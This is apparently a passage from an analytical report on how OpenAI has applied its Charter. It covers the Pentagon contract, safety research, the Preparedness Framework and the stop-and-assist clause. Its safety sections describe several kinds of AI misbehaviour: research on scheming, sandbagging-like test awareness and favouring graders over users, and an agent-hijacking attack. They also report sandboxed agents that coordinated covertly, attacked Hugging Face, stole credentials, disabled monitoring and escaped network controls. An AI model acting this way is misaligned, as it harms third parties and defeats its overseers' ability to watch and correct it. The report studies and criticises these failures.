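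The Pentagon could also rewrite its directive. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the contract's limits because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), by two founders of a legal technology company, examines that claim. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

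OpenAI has a better argument in its technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters rather than installing them on devices such as drones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. These measures make it hard to put an OpenAI model inside a weapon, but they do less to stop an analyst from using one to help draw up a target list. Under the July principles, OpenAI would give such work "heightened scrutiny", but it does not rule out that work or offensive operations.

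Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the July principles forbid the military from using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". That phrase comes from a post that accompanied the principles, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which uses it to describe the Pentagon contract. The principles themselves do not contain it.

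### The backlash and the added clauses

Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users canceled their accounts. In the days after the announcement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and communicated it poorly.

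On March 2 OpenAI published two additions. The first bars the military from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The original text had prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The second requires the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), to have a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

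The surveillance clause seems to be a real concession. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. According to thezvi, whose account relies partly on private sources, the Pentagon's last talks with Anthropic had included its insistence on analyzing such data.

But the word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that the military collects while investigating someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allowed this. The clause also protects only Americans. For people in other countries, the published terms require little more than a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", although the Charter promises to avoid uses that harm humanity.

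Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, backed the revised terms. He also argued that nobody's safety should depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", and he wanted democratic processes to close the remaining gaps before intelligence agencies got access. According to The Decoder, he warned that people could slowly accept major policy decisions made without democratic oversight.

Later disclosures strengthened Brown's argument. In September 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a contract document that the government had released after a lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract did not include it.

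A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Biddle also found a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but the public can't check it without the signed text. According to The Intercept, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in an amendment dated February 27.

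OpenAI may not always know what the military does with its models. In February it said its technical setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but in July it wrote of highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". Anthropic's experience suggests that this limit could be serious. The Intercept noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was asked whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and said he did not know.

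The Intercept's article contains no comparable report about OpenAI's models. But a company that can't see how a customer uses its technology can't know whether it is enabling harm. OpenAI can't show the public that it has kept its promise, although no one has shown that it broke it.

### Capable AI for democratic governments

OpenAI argues in the July principles that refusing to work with democratic governments would also be dangerous. If authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not, the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights. It adds that governments need experience with AI to regulate it well. By this reasoning, an AI laboratory that refused all military work would help concentrate power in the least accountable states.

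The argument is strongest for defensive work. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, OpenAI has given NATO's communications agency access to models that help find and fix weaknesses in its networks, and Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools to protect civilian infrastructure. Much of the Pentagon's use may be office work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* describes a version of ChatGPT that the department's roughly three million staff can use for unclassified planning, logistics and administration.

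OpenAI acknowledges the opposite risk, that giving any government powerful AI "risks concentrating power". It says its duty is "to all of humanity", and that its interests are therefore broader than any one government's. To address the risk through outside oversight, it promises to help courts, lawmakers and auditors understand how agencies use AI, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

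That remedy works only if the government accepts oversight and OpenAI is willing to end the contract when it doesn't. OpenAI says it could do so if the Pentagon violated the terms, and Altman has said the company would refuse unconstitutional orders. But Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic showed how much a refusal could harm a company. OpenAI is also building closer ties with the military. Rai reported in *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* that OpenAI hired Driscoll in November 2026 to advise on national security.

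Competition between laboratories also made any one laboratory's refusal less effective. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warren cited reports that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its conditions. To its credit, OpenAI opposed the supply-chain designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms. But by signing when it did, OpenAI made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic, which was holding out for stricter limits.

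### OpenAI's own power

The Charter's clause is about uses of AI, so it doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's own growth. Altman's 2026 pledge to resist power gathering "in the hands of the few" does cover that growth, since OpenAI could easily be one of the few, with more than a billion weekly users and huge purchases of computing power.

Altman's answer to concentrated power is wide access to AI, which does disperse some power. A tenant with a good chatbot can understand a lease that a landlord's lawyer wrote, and a small firm can do work that once required a specialist.

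OpenAI still controls the models people have access to, though. It decides what the models won't do, how much they cost and when to withdraw them.

OpenAI also limits what people can build with that access. Under its November 2026 policy, customers may not use its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models unless their agreement with OpenAI allows it. OpenAI says such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That is a good reason to restrict copying dangerous capabilities, but the rule also covers competitors that are harmless or have better safeguards than OpenAI's.

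The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that OpenAI does not yet have undue power. Users had a good alternative in Claude, many switched, and OpenAI amended its contract within days. Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, although OpenAI's clarified restrictions on training competing models had taken effect ten days earlier.

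## How has OpenAI applied its commitment to long-term safety research?

In the Charter, OpenAI commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other AI developers to adopt that research. It doesn't define "safe" or promise to finish the research before anyone builds AGI, but the aim is demanding because the technology itself has to become safe. OpenAI has since published much safety research and written rules for testing and releasing its models. Its leaders have also come to rely on two ideas that aren't in the Charter. One is that a company learns to make AI safe partly by releasing it, and the other is that society must become able to withstand what goes wrong.

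### Safety research and the teams behind it

OpenAI came closest to the Charter's aim with its superalignment team. In July 2023, it gave the team four years to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans act as people intend. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products.

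*OpenAI Report Card* lists three more safety teams that OpenAI later dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The closures don't prove that the work stopped, because a company can move researchers to other teams. But superalignment had a deadline and a promised share of computing power, which gave outsiders specific commitments to check.

OpenAI kept publishing safety research. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with an outside laboratory, Apollo Research, on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other goal. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting.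 Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests.

That project served both halves of the Charter's commitment, since OpenAI tested a remedy and published results that its rivals could use. Later work by the two laboratories was less encouraging. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that they showed models can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what users tell them to do as reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) continues.

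OpenAI has also let government testers attack its products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

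In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI has done safety research and shared it, but much of that research shows that the problem remains unsolved.

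### How the Preparedness Framework works

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop further and to release. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tests each new model against two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

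GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, said that with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI trained Astra to resist harmful hacking requests and said it would monitor the model for signs that it had bypassed its safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* quoted Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

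So the threshold did trigger safeguards, somewhat to the product's detriment, but OpenAI had not specified them in advance. When it last revised the framework, in April 2025, it left the standards for Critical models to a later update, which it planned to make before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Astra reached that level before the update and that OpenAI was improvising its protections. It also noted that the framework still described the company as it was before the 2025 recapitalization, although OpenAI had said it would review the text at least once a year.

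OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules on August 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power it needed. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet.

The April 2025 revision also said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. There is some logic to this, because OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding a dangerous capability once it is freely available elsewhere. But two poorly protected systems can be more dangerous than one, and the provision gives the least careful developer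 some influence over OpenAI's standards. It also allows OpenAI to relax its precautions in response to a race, although OpenAI worried in 2018 that a race would leave no time for precautions.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document leaves out the rule that OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches Critical, and it makes outside testing optional. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI has released, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks the newer document, so its legal exposure is greater for the weaker set of commitments.

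### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. It has the right to approve the company's safety decisions and to halt releases, and it can also order lesser measures to reduce a risk under paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum. OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy of the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and the Foundation must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority.

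The committee has strong powers once a model is ready for release, but its powers before then are less clear. Paragraph 9 covers both the development and deployment of models, but paragraph 11 mentions only halting a release, not a training run or an internal test. The committee could probably order a halt to a test as a "mitigation measure" if it heard about the problem in time.

At the 2026 trial, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, described two formal delays, which are good evidence that the company accepts the committee's authority over releases. They matter more because the company's directors may consider only the mission in such decisions. But Not For Private Gain noted that every committee member is a part-time director, and it found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Without staff, the members depend on the company to tell them about problems inside it.

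### What the Hugging Face incident showed about supervision

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on the company's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

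OpenAI had several warnings. In May one of its teams noticed agents using an improvised message board, but did not grasp what it meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed a server a week later, and OpenAI restarted the tests within three days. It learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

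OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and had publicly argued for monitoring models in internal use. But it admitted that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI failed to use safety research it already had, which is worse in one respect than a gap in knowledge, because it could have fixed the problem without new research.

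The investigation afterwards exposed a gap in knowledge about overseeing AI agents. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes investigator Ryan Greenblatt as saying that he and his colleagues lacked "good approaches" for overseeing many agents at once.

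On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth above safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The complaint also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

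OpenAI has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organizations' systems. But an industry-wide problem doesn't explain why OpenAI continued these tests after its own staff had linked suspicious activity to them. The court has not yet ruled on any of Bonta's claims.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI responded by slowing its work on new models. In August it paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defenses, and it did not restart its largest training run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got around OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

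OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. It directs teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the new sandboxes. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

OpenAI is also working toward safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match the rigor of those industries and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

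The pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any statement of principle, because OpenAI lost time while its competitors kept working. Still, each pause was a reaction to agents escaping its controls. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished product, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, which is how the Charter's commitment ought to work in practice.

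### The embedded assessors

On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four evaluators. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had worked with the company before. OpenAI describes some of the terms, and the assessors describe others, including in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

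| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
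| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are good. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give the SSC its complete findings, so the committee will have a source of information outside the company.

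But this is not the access Altman promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things.

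OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This fairly describes a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates how the terms could hinder an outside assessment. If an employee outside the approved list had noticed the agents' message board in May and gone to Apollo Research, its assessors would have had to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth, even though employees with that kind of warning are the people outside assessors most need to hear from.

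### From making AGI safe to making society resilient

Iterative deployment grew out of OpenAI's early worries about GPT-2, and Altman considers it one of the most important things the company has worked out. In 2023 OpenAI argued that safety and capabilities often had to advance together, because its best safety research had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase.

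By 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on resilience. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and Pachocki, who compare building resilience to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. They write that the aim was to make a powerful technology "resilient enough for widespread use", never to stop people from driving.

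The argument about research is largely right. Nobody could have measured scheming in o3 before o3 existed, and CAISI needed a working product to find out how an attacker would hijack it. The approach is also consistent with the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to do the research without saying how. But researchers can study a capable model without hundreds of millions of people using it. A company learns other things from public release, such as how people misuse a product or come to depend on it, and users bear some of the harm.

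OpenAI has had more trouble meeting its own condition that safety keep pace with capabilities, at least in monitoring. It has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Iterative deployment also offers little protection against an accident like the one in July. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and at least one of the models involved had not been released, so people had had no chance to adapt to it.

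Resilience did help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a small hospital or a town's water utility might not have noticed an attack until its systems failed. Hugging Face also bore some of the harm from a test it had never agreed to take part in.

The comparison with cars doesn't hold for the worst risks. A car crash usually harms a few people, and engineers and lawmakers had decades of crashes to learn from. Altman's example of a risk that calls for resilience is a model that helps somebody create a new pathogen. If that pathogen were released, it could kill a great many people before anyone learned anything. Society should prepare for that whatever OpenAI does, so resilience is a sensible addition to the Charter's commitment. It can't replace making the models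 safe, and Altman agrees, writing that he does not mean it as OpenAI's "only safety strategy".

In some of its latest statements, OpenAI has moved back toward proving safety first. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company post saying that nobody should pursue AI systems that improve themselves without human direction "unless and until it can be done safely". In their November 30 statement, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants the test for the first level to be whether people can still monitor the models.

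OpenAI may not have long to meet that standard if Altman is right that it will have AGI by the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI wrote that it keeps models in training away from the internet because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

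## When would OpenAI have to stop competing and assist a rival?

In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it only if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

### How stopping could make AGI safer

OpenAI made the promise because it feared a rushed race in the last stage of AGI development, and the pressure to hurry is greatest when two projects are nearly tied. Suppose a rival could finish an AGI system in June and OpenAI could finish one in July, and each would then need three months of safety tests. If the rival runs its tests, it can't release until September, and OpenAI could release first by skipping its own. The rival can see this, so it has a reason to skip the tests too, even if both companies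 would rather run them.

If OpenAI stops, the rival can test until September without losing to OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff might help it test more thoroughly. But the rival has to believe well in advance that OpenAI will keep its promise to stop, or it will still rush its testing.

OpenAI's leaders have felt this pressure themselves. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage of their September pause when they called for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind.

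The promise could also backfire, because a company that wanted OpenAI's help, or just wanted it to stop competing, would have a reason to get close to AGI as fast as it could. The requirement that the project be safety-conscious offers some protection, since a company that rushed would in theory not qualify.

### The conditions

OpenAI doesn't say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. The most natural reading is that the project must share OpenAI's stated goal, which is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. Nearly every AI company claims to have that goal, so anyone judging a project's values would need other evidence, such as who controls the company, what its legal purpose is, which customers it has turned away, and how it plans to share the gains.

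"Safety-conscious" is easier to check. A judge could look at a company's published tests, its product delays, its accidents, and its response to them. The word "conscious" sets a fairly low standard, because a company can take safety seriously and still not know how to make AGI safe. No project today, including OpenAI, would meet a standard that required a proven method.

The two-year trigger is a better-than-even chance that a rival project will build AGI within two years, which means that the median forecast for its success is less than two years away. At the end of 2026, for example, OpenAI would have to ask whether the rival was more likely than not to have AGI by the end of 2028. If OpenAI put the chance at 55% and stopped competing, there would still be a 45% chance that the rival would not have AGI by then, so OpenAI would want an agreement that allowed it to start competing again.

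Much of the evidence for such a forecast would be in models the rival had not released. Shared measures of AI progress might help, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on some in an essay on November 22, 2026. OpenAI now suggests using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it. If rivals did the same, using the same test text, outsiders could compare their progress, but they still couldn't tell from a perplexity score whether a system could do most economically valuable work.

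The words "before we do" could mean that the rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, or that it looks likely to build AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI came within two years of AGI in January and a rival did so in June, but the rival was moving faster and would probably finish first. OpenAI could keep competing under the first reading but would have to stop under the second. The second reading fits the promise's purpose better, because the pressure to skip safety work comes from the race to finish first.

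OpenAI appointed nobody to decide any of this, so the decision would fall by default to Altman and the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. If they classified it as a safety and security decision, they could consider only the mission. Otherwise, they could also weigh shareholders' losses. OpenAI put the promise under "Long-term safety", which is a good argument for treating it as a safety decision. The Safety and Security Committee would then have a say, but it may not have the power to order the company to help a competitor.

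### What stopping and assisting would involve

In 2018 OpenAI had no products, so to "stop competing" could only mean stopping or redirecting its research toward AGI. Today it could mean closing ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use and many rely on, or only that OpenAI stops training more capable models. Stopping training would be enough to relieve the pressure on the rival, provided that OpenAI didn't use revenue from existing products to pay for a secret effort to catch up.

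"Assist" could mean almost anything from a few safety researchers on loan to a merger.

| Form of assistance | What the rival would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People to run safety tests or look for flaws | Employees can refuse to go, or join a different competitor |
| Computing power | More capacity to test and monitor its systems | ChatGPT's users need much of the same capacity |
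| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A second strong model to study, or to use for checking its own | Each new copy is another that a thief could steal, and a weaker model might be of little use |
| Merger | Everything OpenAI has, under one management | The OpenAI Foundation would have to approve, and the combined company would be very powerful |

Getting the Foundation's approval for a merger would take time because, according to *Not For Private Gain*, the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice protects the public from a bad sale, and it needn't cause much delay if OpenAI has prepared for it.

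Dario Amodei wanted a "merge and assist" clause when he worked at OpenAI, according to his own notes. The published Charter leaves out "merge", so OpenAI may merge with a rival but has not promised to. Even minimal help, such as sending over some research papers, would arguably satisfy the wording, though it would do little for a company with three months of tests to run.

### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

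OpenAI has come close to joining a rival once. After the board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it approached Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, about replacing him and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, two people briefed on the matter told Reuters (*OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, 2023). *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (Palazzolo), which broke the story, described the merger as part of the effort to persuade him to become chief executive.

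Sutskever and Toner remember the talks differently. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, The Information reported. He said the talks soon failed because of "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute, in *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, says these were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors. Sutskever also recalled that Toner had suggested the merger and that other directors had supported it much more than he did. Toner publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that any director other than Sutskever had supported a merger.

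At the 2026 trial, Toner testified about a late-night call on a merger that would have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. According to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, she called his appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". This doesn't contradict her earlier denial, since a director can think an option worth discussing without supporting it. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, which summarizes another news report, says former directors described the merger as "extremely risky". They had expected Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, to steady the company as interim chief executive, but she became unwilling to stay in the role, and the rest of the executive team was threatening to resign.

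The directors were looking for someone to run a company that was falling apart. None of these accounts mentions the stop-and-assist commitment, and nobody reports that the directors thought Anthropic was within two years of AGI, so it would be a mistake to call this a use of the commitment.

The merger talks were still an accidental test of the most complete form of assistance. Anthropic was receptive, according to Sutskever, but the directors couldn't resolve the practical problems in the few days they had, and OpenAI's employees were ready to leave for Microsoft. To merge with a rival for the sake of safety, OpenAI would need to settle matters with its investors and staff long beforehand.

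### A worked example: Anthropic in 2026

The following example applies the conditions to Anthropic, the obvious test case, to illustrate how they work. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI has to stop competing.

Some people think OpenAI already has to stop competing and assist a rival. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarizes a blog post that concludes OpenAI met its own condition for stopping. The post notes that Altman's AGI forecasts had shortened to roughly two years and that OpenAI's main models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

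That conclusion is premature because a leaderboard doesn't show which company will build AGI first. It ranks released models on particular tests or on users' preferences, and the order can change with the next release. By September 2026, OpenAI's own leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were talking about the arrival of AGI in response to what OpenAI had built, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

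The result depends heavily on what counts as AGI:

| What counts as AGI | Is Anthropic within two years of it? | Is Anthropic ahead of OpenAI? | Would OpenAI have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system Altman expects OpenAI to have by the end of 2026 | Yes, if it is less than two years behind OpenAI | No, if Altman is right | No |
| A system better than people at most paid work done on a computer | Plausibly | Disputed | Only if Anthropic is ahead and meets the conditions on values and safety |
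| A system better than people at most paid work of every kind, including physical work | Much less likely | Unclear | Probably not yet |

The top row is odd because the same forecast makes Anthropic "close" to AGI but not ahead. The sooner Altman expects AGI, the more likely it is that Anthropic is also close to building it, but he expects OpenAI to build it first. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, no other project could build AGI "before we do", and the promise would no longer apply. The two companies could then race toward superintelligence, with more dangerous systems, and OpenAI would have no commitment to stop.

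A judge who decided that Anthropic was ahead would also find good evidence that it is safety-conscious. Republic World reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei has called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing. But Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

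Anthropic's own researchers disagree about whether the company is safety-conscious. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of gambling with people's lives. By his account, Anthropic probably isn't safety-conscious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger. But he wrote in a post that Axios quoted that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", while admitting that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

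People would disagree even more about a rival's values. Someone who fears concentrated power might see Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as proof that it has the right values, while Hegseth saw it as a reason to shut the company out of government work. OpenAI might say that the two companies share a mission but disagree about how a democracy should use AI.

I think a fair judge would say Anthropic probably meets the conditions on values and safety, at least as well as OpenAI would. It is less clear whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence.

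### What OpenAI has said since 2018

OpenAI still cited its commitment to stop competing and assist a rival in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. Three months later, *Governance of superintelligence* described two other ways to prevent a dangerous race. Major governments could set up a project that "many current efforts become part of", or the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grew each year. In a joint project, nobody would have to decide which company was ahead or whether its values were good enough for the others to step aside.

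OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring proposal would have dropped this commitment by default, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the plans. The commitment survived the October 2025 restructuring because the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter.

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI wrote in a short biography of Altman for its *Event Replay* (2026) that it "remains governed by the nonprofit and its original charter today". This may refer to the 2018 Charter or to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Either way, Altman published the new principles 20 days later without the stop-and-assist commitment. Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which was an understandable reading but went too far, since OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter.

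The closest thing to a replacement for the Charter's commitment to stop competing and assist is Altman's statement that he expects OpenAI to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts". The Charter has OpenAI help the rival go ahead, whereas Altman has OpenAI work with others "before proceeding further with our work", so it would still be competing when the collaboration ended. Such a collaboration could prevent an accident if everyone slowed down together, but a rival with a one-month lead couldn't rely on OpenAI to stop competing and help it.

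In its November 30 statement, OpenAI moved further from the idea of stepping aside. It wants developers to keep competing while working together on common safety standards, and it doesn't want one company to dominate the industry. This position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with a promise to put OpenAI's resources behind whichever careful company is ahead.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still holds to the commitment and to describe what it has done to prepare. It said OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it now regards the commitment. It also argued that the commitment sets OpenAI's mission apart from an ordinary AI company's. OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, and a company with that mission would have no reason to stop competing.

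### Objections to the promise, and some replies

OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met the conditions. Brockman and the employees who own stock would lose a lot of money if it stopped competing, and every condition is vague enough that even an honest person with that stake could conclude the rival fell short. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria now, before it knows which company they would favor, and by giving the decision to people without a financial interest. It could start with Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board.

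OpenAI would also need a way to verify a rival's progress, which the rival might exaggerate to get OpenAI out of the way or hide to protect its secrets. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. If the same evaluators had good access to both, they could compare the two confidentially and report only whether the conditions were met. The access OpenAI has given so far wouldn't be enough.

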